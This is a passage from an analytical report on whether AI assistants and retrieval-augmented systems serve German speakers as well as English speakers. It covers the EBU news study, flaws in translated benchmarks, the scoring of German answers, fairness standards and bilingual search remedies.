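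An answer in the Swiss broadcaster SRF's set shows how the two measures differ. Asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, ChatGPT responded that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary. That is true, but the SRF article it cited describes the EU as reluctant to criticise Hungary. In the set from ZDF, one of Germany's two national public broadcasters, Copilot credited ZDF with an analysis of the Los Angeles fires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London. *European Broadcasting Union*, a report on the study from the German technology news site heise, describes a similar case. Perplexity claimed that Tagesschau, the news programme of the other national broadcaster, ARD, described Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but the article it cited did not.

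The assistants almost never abstained. They refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

### The German-language broadcasters

ARD, ZDF and SRF tested the assistants in German. Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, tested them in English, as did the BBC, Canada's CBC and NPR in the United States. DW's result is therefore not evidence about how the assistants perform in German.

The EBU report's section on countries and languages gives only the lowest and highest results, without naming the broadcasters. The BBC's figure appears elsewhere in the report, and DW published its own figure in *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). NPR's account, *Global study on news integrity in AI assistants shows need for safeguards* (2025), repeats only the overall figures.

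| Answers graded by | Language | Any significant problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | English | 37 |
| DW | English | 53 |
| CBC, NPR | English | no separate figures |
| ARD, ZDF, SRF | German | no separate figures |
| Lowest of the 23 sets | not named | 26 |
| Highest of the 23 sets | not named | 67 |

There are 23 sets because the Finnish broadcaster graded answers in both Finnish and Swedish.

The BBC and DW both worked in English, but their results differ by 16 points. Of the study's 597 English answers, the BBC graded 237, including answers to its own additional questions. That leaves 360 for the other three broadcasters, or 30 questions put to four assistants by each broadcaster, so DW's figure seems to cover about 120 answers. With these sample sizes, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 27 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

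The test language was the same, so it can't explain this difference either. The remaining possible explanations are the journalists, the questions and the sources. If these can change the result by 16 points within one language, a similar difference between the BBC and ARD would be weak evidence that German was the cause.

How large would a difference between the German and English sets have to be? Among 23 results, the highest and lowest usually lie about 3.9 standard deviations apart. The range from 26% to 67% thus suggests a standard deviation of about 10.6 points between sets. For the average of three German sets and the average of four English ones,

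SE(difference) = 10.6 × √(1/3 + 1/4) = 8.1

The averages would have to differ by about 16 points to exceed the ordinary variation between broadcasters. Most language gaps measured in other experiments with capable models are smaller, so even if the EBU published the results for ARD, ZDF and SRF, they could reveal only a very large gap.

### Is the problem independent of language?

The EBU (2025) concluded in its press release that the problem "is not tied to language, market or AI assistant". The study supports this well if it means that serious problems occurred everywhere, since even the best set had significant problems in 26% of the answers.

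Problems "not tied to" language could still be more common in one language than in another. The same sentence applies that description to assistants, even though the rate of problems ranged from 30% for Perplexity to 76% for Gemini. A similarly large gap between English and German would therefore also be compatible with the description.

The sets also differ by more than chance would explain. If every set had about 120 answers and the same underlying rate of 45%, the lowest and highest of the 23 results would typically be around 36% and 54%. The actual range was more than twice as wide. Language may be part of the reason, but the EBU report is more cautious about this than the press release. It states that the research was "not designed to provide comparisons between countries or languages" and lists language skills among the possible causes of the variation.

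One comparison in the report does point to an advantage for English, where answers were significantly less likely to lack source links. A program can detect links, so differences between journalists don't affect this result. The comparison is with all languages, including English, so it understates the gap between English and the others. However, the report doesn't give separate figures for German, and a linked page may not support the answer.

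### Why the sets are hard to compare

Each broadcaster's journalists graded its set of answers. The BBC and the EBU gave them detailed instructions and examples, and project teams checked the significant problems the journalists marked. Some differences in strictness surely remained, and no group of bilingual graders scored both the German and the English sets. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. This may have made the journalists stricter in every language, which would affect the overall level of reported problems more than the differences between languages.

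The core questions come from searches by BBC audiences, supplemented with data from the EBU. The team favoured topics that as many of the broadcasters as possible had covered, so most questions concern international stories with plenty of English coverage. Questions about a German state election or pension reform depend much more on German sources. The core questions can therefore miss the cases where a gap between English and German is most likely. The additional local questions could reveal such gaps, but they differ between broadcasters, and the main results exclude them.

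Translation apparently changed at least one of the core questions. The English version is "Is climate change getting better?", but the report translates ARD's German version back into English as "Can climate change be stopped?", which calls for a forecast rather than a description of the present. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 38% of answers to this question, one of the six highest rates, so the difference in wording could easily have affected the results.

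Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. ARD's prompt, for example, asked for Tagesschau articles, and the BBC's asked for BBC articles. In RAG terms, the document collection changed along with the language. A broadcaster whose website is easy to search may get better results for that reason alone.

In everyday use, the assistants may not be able to read these sources, because many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites and lifted the blocks only for the test. NPR lifted its blocks for about two weeks.

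German users may get answers from English pages. Brantner and colleagues studied Copilot in five languages and found that English-language sources dominated its answers about politics, according to fög (2025), a media research centre at the University of Zurich. In the EBU study, the Georgian broadcaster noticed the same tendency even though its prompts asked for Georgian sources.

### Newer assistants and a test without graders

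The assistants have changed since the EBU study. By October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37%. The EBU planned to look for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

The more recent *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Every day, a language model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) from articles that the BBC's service in that language had published that day. A program compared the chosen letter with the correct one, which avoided the problem of different graders. The study did not test German.

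All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. With 350 questions per language, chance can't explain a difference of 10 points or more. The Hindi questions may have been harder, since they came from different articles, but Suzgun and colleagues point to the chatbots' sources. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages reported different details from the Hindi articles.

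This is evidence against the stronger reading of the EBU's conclusion, because the language of the question clearly mattered for Hindi users. The results are more encouraging for German users, because French, which like German has a large press and plenty of text online, was within 2 points of English. German would probably be similar, but this is a guess because the test has not been run in German. The BBC's pages are also unusually easy to find, so the gap between German and English could be wider for questions about a regional German newspaper.

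Retrieval was again the main weakness. Across all languages, over 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right source or finding the wrong one. When the chatbots had the right source, they almost always answered correctly. The Düsseldorf figure of 80% came from older models and a small collection of medical passages, but commercial search systems with newer models show the same pattern.

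The high scores depend partly on the question format. When Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions without answer options, accuracy fell by 16% to 17% on average. When they added a false detail to the questions, models that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. Neither result shows whether German users would be affected more than English ones.

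Real users also write questions less carefully than researchers do. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study by North Rhine-Westphalia's media regulator, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, examines whether people type keywords or full questions when they ask chatbots about politics, and how often this triggers a web search. The regulator notes that earlier research used almost only idealised prompts, although answers depend heavily on the wording. If a few German keywords don't trigger a search, the assistant answers from its training data alone, and the user loses the benefit of retrieval, which nearly tripled GPT-4o mini's correct answers in Düsseldorf.

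## What translated tests can and cannot show

The broadcasters in the EBU study had different journalists, different sources and sometimes different question wordings, so nobody can tell how much of the variation between them came from language. A parallel test avoids this problem by asking a system the same questions in English and in German. Since the facts and the difficulty stay the same, any difference in scores should come from the language.

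A translated test isolates the effect of language only if translation changes nothing else. On machine-translated tests in European languages, translation errors alone seem to lower models' scores by about 4 points, which is close to the size of many language gaps. Other flaws in translated tests make a system look better in German than it is. Translated tests are therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the gap between English and German.

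### Questions that translation spoils

Suppose a program translates "How long is the notice period during probation?" as "Wie lang ist der Mitteilungszeitraum während der Bewährung?" The German question is about the notification period during a suspended sentence. The staff handbook doesn't answer that, so a good system abstains, and the test counts the abstention as a failure. Translation errors like this make the gap between English and German scores look larger than it is.

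Even a few of them matter. Say translation spoils 5% of the German questions, and a system answers 80% of sound questions correctly in both languages but none of the spoiled ones:

English: 0.80

German: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.76

The test shows a false gap of 4 points. More generally, if translation spoils a share e of the questions, and the system scores p on sound questions and q on spoiled ones, its German score falls by e × (p − q). In a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing would bring q to about 25% and reduce the false gap to 2.75 points.

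Real translations tend to have many small errors rather than a few fatal ones. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied EU20, five English tests machine-translated with DeepL into 20 European languages. They had language models mark the translation errors, then compared eight other models' accuracy on questions with and without errors, adjusting for whether each model had solved the English original. When GPT-5.2 marked the errors, accuracy was 6.8 points lower on questions with at least one error. These were 63% of the data, so the overall loss was about 0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points.

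GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were. But if it marked some harmless changes as errors, the 63% would be too high and the 6.8 points too low, so their product would be about the same. A bigger uncertainty is that complicated questions probably have more translation errors and may also be harder to answer in another language, even when translated well.

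The 4.3 points are also an average over several languages, and the loss in German is probably smaller. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026), a separate audit of EU20, used a program to rate the translations from 0 to 1. German, Danish and Swedish scored highest, at about 0.87 to 0.88, while Latvian scored 0.75.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) points to a loss of similar size. It compared model scores on human and Google Translate translations of the same questions. Averaged over languages, all 11 models scored lower on the machine translations, the three best by 4.4 to 5.8 points. In individual languages the difference could be much larger, and sometimes models did better on the machine translation.

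XRAG used professional translators, so these losses should not simply be subtracted from its gaps. Nobody has measured how many of its German questions contain errors.

Mistakes in the English original can affect the gap too. One science question in EU20 has "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and DeepL translated this as "terrestrische Pflanzen". A model reading the English may well guess that a letter is missing, but the German words "Pflanzen" and "Planeten" differ too much for the mistake to look like a typo.

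Some faults are easier to find because part of the question is missing. The audit found that 63 of the 10,042 questions in HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the best continuation of a text, had no German version. Another 327 had empty answer options in at least one language. The audit also found a less visible problem in ARC, the science test, where models see sample questions before the real one. The translations drew these samples from a mixture of easy and hard questions, while the English version drew them only from the matching set. English and translated scores could therefore come from prompts with different sample questions.

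German word order causes trouble when a test's makers translate the parts of a sentence separately. For example, "Because it was raining, the woman" and its continuation "opened her umbrella" become "Weil es regnete, die Frau" and "öffnete ihren Schirm". The result is ungrammatical because the verb "öffnete" has to come before "die Frau". *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of training models for German, identifies word order as the main issue with existing German tests of this kind. The researchers retranslated the tests with a newer model and discarded the questions that still did not work (under 0.5%).

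Measuring a gap doesn't require the expense of checking every translated question by hand, because in a paired comparison only questions with different outcomes count towards the gap. In the earlier example with 250 questions, 45 were answered correctly only in English and 18 only in German, so a bilingual reader would have to check 63. If she found that translation had spoiled 10 of the 45, removing those 10 would reduce the gap from 10.8 points to (35 − 18)/240, or 7.1. She should check the 18 as well, since checking only the German failures would bias the result.

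Translation errors can also hide a gap between English and German in tests of abstention, which measure whether a system declines questions that the documents do not answer. Such a question remains unanswerable when its German translation is garbled, and the system may be more likely to decline it. The test would then overstate how well German users are protected from invented answers.

### Translated German can be too easy

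Translated text often follows the wording and sentence structure of the original. This can make the search much easier than with documents originally written in German.

In the German employee's handbook, the sentence that answers the question about the "Kündigungsfrist" contains the words "Frist" and "kündigen" instead. If a firm translates an English handbook, the sentence may read "Während der Probezeit beträgt die Kündigungsfrist zwei Wochen". The translated question will probably use "Kündigungsfrist" too, because a translation program tends to translate "notice period" the same way each time. Keyword search then finds the sentence easily, so the test doesn't measure the problem that native German documents cause.

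If only the questions are translated and the documents were originally written in German, the test instead makes the gap between English and German look larger than it is. A translator who has not seen the manual for a fertiliser spreader may translate "lock nut" as "Sicherungsmutter" where the manual has "Kontermutter". Keyword search then fails on a question that a German mechanic would have asked using the manual's term.

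The way people write the questions also matters in a native test. For *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR*, Möller, Risch and Pietsch (2021) collected 13,722 German questions on German Wikipedia passages. The question writers saw the passage but were told to use synonyms and a different word order wherever possible. In a search of 2.8 million passages, BM25 returned the right one among its first ten results for only 46.5% of the questions. Their semantic retriever, trained on such questions, did so for 61.0%. BM25 did far better in VisR-Bench, partly because the documents were short but probably also because the questions reused more of the page's words.

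GermanQuAD is old, and the models tested on it are tiny by current standards and could only mark an answer in a passage, not write one. The results are still of interest because they include a model trained on machine-translated questions. SQuAD is the English collection that GermanQuAD is modelled on. In the last column, an answer counts as right if it overlaps at all with the text a person marked in the passage.

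| Model | Training questions | Exact match (%) | Word overlap, F1 (%) | Right place in the passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELECTRA base (German) | SQuAD translated into German | 47.2 | 65.9 | 77.7 |
| XLM-R base (multilingual) | English SQuAD | 49.1 | 68.6 | 79.9 |
| GELECTRA base (German) | translated SQuAD, then GermanQuAD | 58.7 | 78.2 | 86.8 |
| XLM-R base (multilingual) | English SQuAD, then GermanQuAD | 59.3 | 78.1 | 85.8 |
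| People | – | 66.4 | 89.5 | 96.4 |

A multilingual model with no German training questions did slightly better than a German model trained on translated ones. This is weak evidence against translation, because the difference is only 2 to 3 points and the multilingual model was more than twice as large and used a newer version of SQuAD. Adding questions written in German helped far more. Part of that gain must come from more training data in the same style as the test, but Möller and colleagues have good reason to conclude that translated data could not fully replace German questions at the time.

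### American questions in German

Even a perfectly translated test can contain questions about the wrong country. Many multilingual tests are based on MMLU, a large English collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. It includes American history and law, and one set of questions is about what is wrong by US moral standards. A model answering the German translation still has to judge what Americans would consider wrong.

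For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had people review 2,850 of these questions, usually with more than three reviewers per question. The reviews found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions about Western culture, 73.9% required knowledge of the United States and only a small share required knowledge of Germany.

The team also improved the translations. Reviewers changed more than a third of the machine-translated questions they looked at, and for German the team used an existing professional translation from OpenAI. Better translations reduce the risk of spoiled questions but do not remove the American content.

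When a model has to answer without documents, questions about American subjects probably inflate the gap between its English and German scores. Most of what it learns about American law is in English, which helps when the question is in English too. Conversely, a model may do better in German on questions about German labour law, such as the role of the "Betriebsrat" (works council), but a test translated from English is unlikely to include such questions.

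When a model answers from retrieved documents, its prior knowledge matters less. But a translated test can hide a gap between English and German performance because it lacks German subjects. Questions about "Elternzeit" (parental leave) or "Kurzarbeit" (a scheme for temporarily reduced hours) test whether the search can handle German terms and compounds. A system could do well on translated questions about American companies and still fail on questions like these.

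Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for questions with and without cultural content. The ranking of the 14 models they tested changed more on the cultural questions, with an average of 5.7 changes in rank per language, compared with 3.4 on the others. Some of this is surely chance, because there were only 792 cultural questions and 2,058 others.

### Two versions of one document

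A parallel test of a RAG system needs parallel documents as well as parallel questions. Organisations often have a document in both languages but update only one version. If a university raises a fee in its German examination rules without updating the English translation, a system can read both correctly and give different answers. A test with reference answers from the English version would mark the German answer wrong and overstate how far German scores fall behind English ones. With reference answers from the German version, it would mark the English answer wrong and understate that gap. The German manual in Agri-Query was three years newer than the English one, so the two could differ in this way.

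In *Not All Languages are Equal*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid such differences by using invented facts. They collected Wikipedia articles in eight languages, moved the dates to 2124 to 2200 and replaced the names with fictional ones. Three experts per language checked that each article answered its question. This produced 197 articles and questions in each language. Models cannot answer questions about invented facts from memory, so a gap between languages has to come from reading the article or writing the answer. The languages are English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, but not German.

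The scores below are averages over languages. They measure the share of three-character sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

| Model | Type | Question and article in the same language | Question and article in different languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | open | 84.5 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 82.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | open | 78.5 | 53.6 |
| Aya 23 35B | open | 77.7 | 58.9 |
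| Aya 23 8B | open | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 63.8 | 55.5 |

A large open model and a closed one led the table, and the oldest closed model came last when the languages matched. The gaps also varied by model. GPT-3.5 scored 72.8 in English and 32.7 in Arabic, while the much smaller Qwen2 7B scored 79.2 in Arabic. As in XRAG, whether a model is open is a poor predictor of its gap. These results can't be applied to German, which has far more training text than Arabic.

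Wu and colleagues also gave the models eight articles at once, each in a different language and with a different answer. Most models chose the English answer most often. If they behave the same way with German, a firm that keeps an outdated English translation in its collection risks giving German users the outdated rule even though the German version is correct.

### Matching German answers

Comparing the words of an answer with the reference answer is less reliable in German than in English, because a correct answer can fail an exact match just by having a different adjective ending, as in the earlier example of "deutsche Sprache".

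Comparing three-character sequences, as Wu and colleagues do, is less strict. Suppose an employee asks how to request parental leave, the reference answer is "schriftlicher Antrag" (written application) and the model answers "mit einem schriftlichen Antrag" (with a written application). The German answer contains 15 of the reference's 18 sequences and scores 83%, while the English answer scores 100%. Both answers are right, but the scoring adds 17 points to the gap between the languages on this question.

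Compounds cause bigger losses. In English, the answer "period of notice" contains both words of the reference "notice period", so F1 is 0.80. In German, the answer "Frist für die Kündigung" shares no whole word with the reference "Kündigungsfrist", so F1 is zero.

German uses a decimal comma, so 2.5 metres is written "2,5 m". A scoring program that treats commas as English thousands separators reads this as 25 and marks a right answer wrong. Hupkes and Bogoychev remove all punctuation before comparing answers, which makes "2,5" match "2.5" but also lets a wrong answer of "25" match.

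The GermanQuAD results show how much exact matching can miss. When the team scored one person's answers against two other people's, 66.4% matched exactly, but 96.4% pointed to the right place in the passage. The two measures can also disagree about whether a model has improved. On the German part of XQuAD, a translated test, training the smaller German model on GermanQuAD lowered its exact-match score from 59.2% to 45.6% but raised the share of answers in the right place from 82.9% to 85.0%. The exact-match score fell because the model had learned to mark more complete answers, such as "in the constellation Leo" rather than "Leo".

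Scoring by exact match does not always favour English. In MultiLoKo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept writing long explanations in English when it should have given only the answer. Its English score fell to 4.8%, which made it appear 24 points better in other languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore left the model out of their comparisons between languages. An LLM judge would accept most such variations in the form of an answer, but may not be equally strict in English and German.

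### Local questions and translated ones

MultiLoKo was made to find out how far translated questions mislead. It has 500 questions in each of 31 languages, including German, about subjects that matter to its speakers but are little known elsewhere. Professional translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions from those languages into English. The models answered all of them without documents.

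Within a single language, scores on local questions and on questions translated from English differed by up to 22 points. The order of the languages by difficulty also changed, but the ranking of the models did not. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated tests may be good enough for comparing models but not for deciding which languages need work. They show the German results only in charts, so they give no exact figure for the difference in German.

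In most languages, models answered questions about local subjects better in the local language than in English translation. The average advantage was 3.1 points for GPT-4o, 6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6.4 for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model. A test translated only from English would miss this advantage, so a parallel test made from German questions could show a much smaller English lead, or even a German one.

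Of the questions they got right in at least one of the two languages, even the best models got fewer than half right in both. A test could therefore show equal scores even though German and English users get wrong answers to different questions.

### The scores that developers publish

*Multilingual support* gives the scores of Anthropic's current closed models on the human-translated German version of Global-MMLU, each as a share of the same model's English score. The last column converts these shares into points, assuming an English score of 90%.

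| Model | German score as a share of English (%) | Language gap if English is 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.4 | 2.3 |

The gaps between German and English are small and seem to have narrowed quickly. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists German scores at 97.1% of English scores for Claude Opus 4 and 94.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. The smallest of the new models does about as well by this measure as the largest did in 2025, although the test conditions may have changed since then.

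The smallest gaps are uncertain because Anthropic leaves out questions that a safety filter blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for any score. That is more than the German shortfall of the three larger models. If the missing German questions were harder than the missing English ones, the true gap would be wider.

OpenAI has disclosed less about its recent models. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, a language-industry trade press report, OpenAI tested GPT-5 in 2025 on professional translations of MMLU in 13 languages, and the reasoning version did slightly worse in German than the earlier o3. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section on performance by language.

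Developers appear to have published no comparable German scores for open models released in 2026. An older result, dated October 2025, comes from Wizwand, a website that collects test results. Its page *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite* lists OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at 77.4% in English and 77.8% in German. In a second run, where a translator first put every question into English, the model scored 78.2% in English. Translation should not have changed the English questions, so the 0.8-point difference between the runs is probably noise, and it is twice the German lead of 0.4 points. The result suggests that a small open model can have almost no gap between the two languages on multiple-choice questions, but it can't show whether the open models of 2026 keep up with the closed ones in German.

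None of these scores shows how reliable the same models are in a RAG system, because the tests leave out the search. Suppose a generator does equally well in both languages, answering 95% of questions correctly with the right passage and 10% without it. If the search finds that passage for 90% of English questions but only 75% of German ones, the system's accuracy is still almost 13 points lower in German.

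The published scores can also overstate the gap between languages, which narrowed for every model that Qi and colleagues tested when the passage was in the user's language. But multiple-choice questions tend to hide weaknesses in writing, and they don't show whether a model answers in the wrong language or abstains when it should. Anthropic ran its tests at the highest reasoning effort, which many firms would find too slow or expensive for everyday questions.

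### What native tests cost

A native test has none of the translation problems. Its questions are about what German speakers want to know, in the words they use. A firm that wants to find out how often its German users get a right answer needs a native test.

Good questions take a lot of work, however. For MultiLoKo, people first judged whether a passage was of local interest, and native speakers then wrote questions about it. Reviewers from another company checked each question, and two more people answered it. The team threw out a question if either of them disagreed with the original answer. Counting the translator, at least five people worked on each question. If that adds up to an hour per question, 200 questions take one person five weeks of full-time work. GermanQuAD's question writers were trained in a two-hour workshop, and an expert checked the first 300 questions from each of them.

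A native test also can't isolate the effect of language. In MultiLoKo, the models' second-highest average score was in Tagalog, a Philippine language with far less training text than German. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog questions were easier. The German and English questions in native tests such as NoMIRACL and MEMERAG may also differ in difficulty.

### Translating in both directions

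MultiLoKo's design offers a way to combine the two kinds of test. English speakers write half of the questions and German speakers the other half, and translators put each half into the other language. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Questions written by | Asked in English (%) | Asked in German (%) | Language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 84 | 76 | 8 |
| German speakers | 77 | 75 | 2 |

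The usual parallel test would use only the first row and report a gap of 8 points. A native test would compare 84% with 75% and report 9. To see what the true gap might be, let g be the loss from using German and t the loss from asking a question outside the language in which someone wrote it. That second loss includes translation errors as well as the advantage that models have on local subjects in the local language. In the first row, the German questions are the translations, so the gap is g + t. In the second row, the English questions are the translations, so the gap is g − t. The average of the two is g:

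(8 + 2)/2 = 5 points

t is half the difference between them, or 3 points. The German speakers' questions are also harder in this example, but this does not affect either gap, because each row compares the same questions.

The calculation assumes that t is the same in both directions. If translation into German lowers scores by 3 points and translation into English lowers them by only 1, the average comes out 1 point too high. A bilingual reader would reduce this error by checking the questions with different outcomes. Averaging does not cancel flaws that affect German in both directions, such as a scoring program that mishandles word endings.

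For a RAG system, the documents have to exist in both languages, and someone has to confirm that both versions contain the answer. Some documents should be originally German and others originally English, because a German handbook translated into English tests the search differently from an English one translated into German. If a quarter of the questions are answered correctly in only one of the two languages, the test needs about 380 questions for the 95% interval around a measured 5-point gap to exclude zero. Each group would write 190 of them, fewer than MultiLoKo has for a single language.

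## Serving German speakers fairly

Once an organisation has measured its language gap, it has to decide whether the gap is acceptable and what to do about it. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on what the organisation owes its users, and three reasonable standards of fairness can lead to three different conclusions about the same system.

Of the remedies researchers have measured for German, searching in both German and English looks the most promising. It raised the share of German queries with sufficient search results from 59.8% to 71.5%. Translating the retrieved passages into English improved German answers by only about one point. Organisations are legally free to make most of these choices themselves.

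### Three standards of fairness

Suppose a city runs an assistant that answers questions about housing, child and unemployment benefits from the city's own guidance. It answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 84% in German. The guidance contains the answer to every question, so the assistant fails whenever it declines to answer, though this kind of failure is fairly harmless.

| Out of 100 questions | English | German |
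|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90 | 84 |
| Abstains and refers the user to an adviser | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 3 |

The first standard is equal accuracy. People with the same entitlements should have the same chance of a right answer, whichever language they use. The assistant does not meet this standard, because its accuracy is 6 points lower in German than in English.

Under the second standard, the service has to reach a minimum accuracy in every language. The assistant passes in both languages if the minimum is 80%, but fails in German if it is 85%. The city therefore needs a reason for the minimum it chooses, such as how often its telephone advisers get the same questions right. A minimum of 80% also permits a large gap between languages, since a system with 99% in English and 81% in German would pass.

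The third standard is equal protection from harmful errors. A person who gets a wrong answer may miss a deadline or never apply, while someone the assistant refers to an adviser loses perhaps half an hour. By this standard, English speakers get worse service, with 5 wrong answers per 100 questions compared with 3 for German speakers.

How much worse is a wrong answer than a referral? Let a referral cost 1 and a wrong answer cost w. The total cost per 100 questions is then

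English: 5 + 5w

German: 13 + 3w

The two are equal at w = 4, so if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a referral, German speakers are better off despite the lower accuracy. A wrong application deadline surely does more harm than that, but wrong opening hours may not. The calculation also assumes that the adviser is available and speaks the user's language.

The most defensible rule for an advice service sets a minimum accuracy and a limit on serious errors for each language separately. The gap between English and German is still worth measuring, because a higher English score on comparable questions suggests that the German service could be better.

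### Lowering the better service

The city could quickly make accuracy equal by giving English speakers a weaker model. English speakers would then get correct answers to six fewer questions in every hundred, and German speakers would gain nothing. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and it is a good reason not to make equal accuracy a strict rule.

A strict rule would also block useful improvements. An update that raises English accuracy from 90% to 95% and German from 84% to 86% helps both groups, but it widens the gap from 6 to 9 points.

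If the city's developers spend less time on English and more on German, accuracy might fall from 90% to 89% in English and rise from 84% to 88% in German. The small loss for English speakers would make a larger gain for German speakers possible.

The objection is also weaker when users compete. Suppose a housing fund pays out first come, first served until it runs out. Better advice in English then helps English speakers get money that would otherwise go to German speakers. The city could reasonably hold back the English assistant until the German one is ready, although changing how the fund allocates its money would be better.

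### Accuracy, privacy and control

Questions about benefits reveal people's income, debts, illnesses and family troubles. A city that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid sending these questions to an outside company, and that privacy may justify accepting somewhat less accurate answers.

Suppose a closed model would answer 88% of German questions correctly and a local open one 84%. If 5% of people wouldn't use the closed model because of privacy worries, it would give a right answer to only 0.95 × 0.88 = 83.6% of those who need one, slightly fewer than the local model. This assumes that everyone would be willing to use the local model and that people who don't ask get no answer elsewhere. The city would have to survey its residents to find out how many would avoid the closed model.

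The other advantage of open models is control. Their weights don't change unless the operator changes them, so a test result remains valid for longer. The operator can also correct answers in the wrong language while the model is writing them. Privacy and control depend on running the whole system locally, including the search, which the Düsseldorf team did not do.

The loss of accuracy may also fall mainly on German speakers. Small open models are the easiest to run locally, and in several of the earlier tests they lost much more accuracy in German than large models did. A city that compares a local model with a closed one only in English could badly underestimate how much accuracy its German users lose. It should also set a limit on serious errors before it compares the models, because the privacy of a local model does little to make up for an error that makes someone miss a deadline.

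### Searching in German, English or both

XRAG tested models on questions with prepared articles, but an appendix examines what real users would find. Liu and colleagues used a commercial dataset from the web-traffic company SimilarWeb, taking questions that people in Germany, Japan and Spain had asked language models. They kept only questions in the local language and searched Google twice for each, once with the original question on the country's version of Google and once with an English translation on the US version.

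Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whether the results contained enough information for a satisfactory answer. It took the user's country into account, so the results for a German tax question had to cover German tax rules.

| Users in | Local language only (%) | English only (%) | Both (%) | Gain from adding English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 59.8 | 56.3 | 71.5 | 11.7 |
| Japan | 61.1 | 44.3 | 68.3 | 7.2 |
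| Spain | 57.9 | 48.4 | 68.9 | 11.0 |

For users in Germany, adding the English search raised the share by 11.7 points, more than in the other two countries. If the combined results are sufficient whenever at least one of the searches is, and only then, the German queries divide as follows:

- both searches sufficient: 59.8 + 56.3 − 71.5 = 44.6%
- only the German search: 15.2%
- only the English search: 11.7%
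- neither: 28.5%

An English-only search would fail on about one in four of the queries where a German search would succeed (15.2 out of 59.8).

Liu and colleagues do not report the number of queries behind these figures, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error, and they describe no human check of Claude's verdicts. The combined results are also longer than either set alone, so some of the gain might have come from reading further down the German results. Liu and colleagues did not test this possibility.

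Adding an English search also helps only if there are English documents to find. The open web has plenty on almost every topic, but a city whose guidance exists only in German gains nothing. If the city has translated some pages into English, the second search may return outdated translations.

Bilingual search costs a translation of the question (unless the embedding model is multilingual), a second search and, if the system keeps all the results, up to twice as many passages for the generator to read. More passages mean more distractions. Suppose the generator answers 80% of questions correctly when the passages are sufficient and 10% when they are not. With German search alone, accuracy is

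0.598 × 0.80 + 0.402 × 0.10 = 0.519

With both searches, the same overall accuracy requires only 69% on questions with sufficient passages:

(0.519 − 0.285 × 0.10) / 0.715 = 0.686

Bilingual search therefore helps unless the extra passages lower that accuracy by more than 11 points. This could happen, since six distracting articles lowered the accuracy of the models in XRAG by 13 to 25 points. An operator should search in both languages but give the model only the best few passages. The selection need not penalize passages for being in English, because *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization* (2025) found that irrelevant passages did harm in every language, and slightly more in the user's own.

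*Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2026) is the final version of a 2025 paper mentioned earlier for its strict rule on answer language. It compares the answers models give when Wikipedia is searched in the language of the question with those they give when it is searched in many languages at once. For languages with plenty of text online, Command R gained an average of 4.4 points from the wider search, Llama 3 8B gained 4.1 and GPT-4o gained 3.6.

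There is no published figure for the gain in German alone, but German questions probably had less to gain than most. On MKQA, a translated set of general-knowledge questions, 86% of the passages retrieved for German questions were in German and 10% were in English, even with the wider search. Mixing languages also made the answers depend more on the order of the passages, mainly with Llama 3 8B.

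### Translating the question

An organisation with mostly English documents can translate the German question into English and search with that. This takes the least work of these remedies, because a question is only a sentence long. Ranaldi and colleagues tested it with Google Translate and report only averages across languages. These are the average MKQA scores for languages with plenty of text, which should include German. The scores are based on matching three-character sequences.

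| Method | GPT-4o | Command R | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 55.5 | 48.7 | 47.4 |
| Question translated, English search | 61.1 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
| Search in the question's language | 60.5 | 54.9 | 54.0 |
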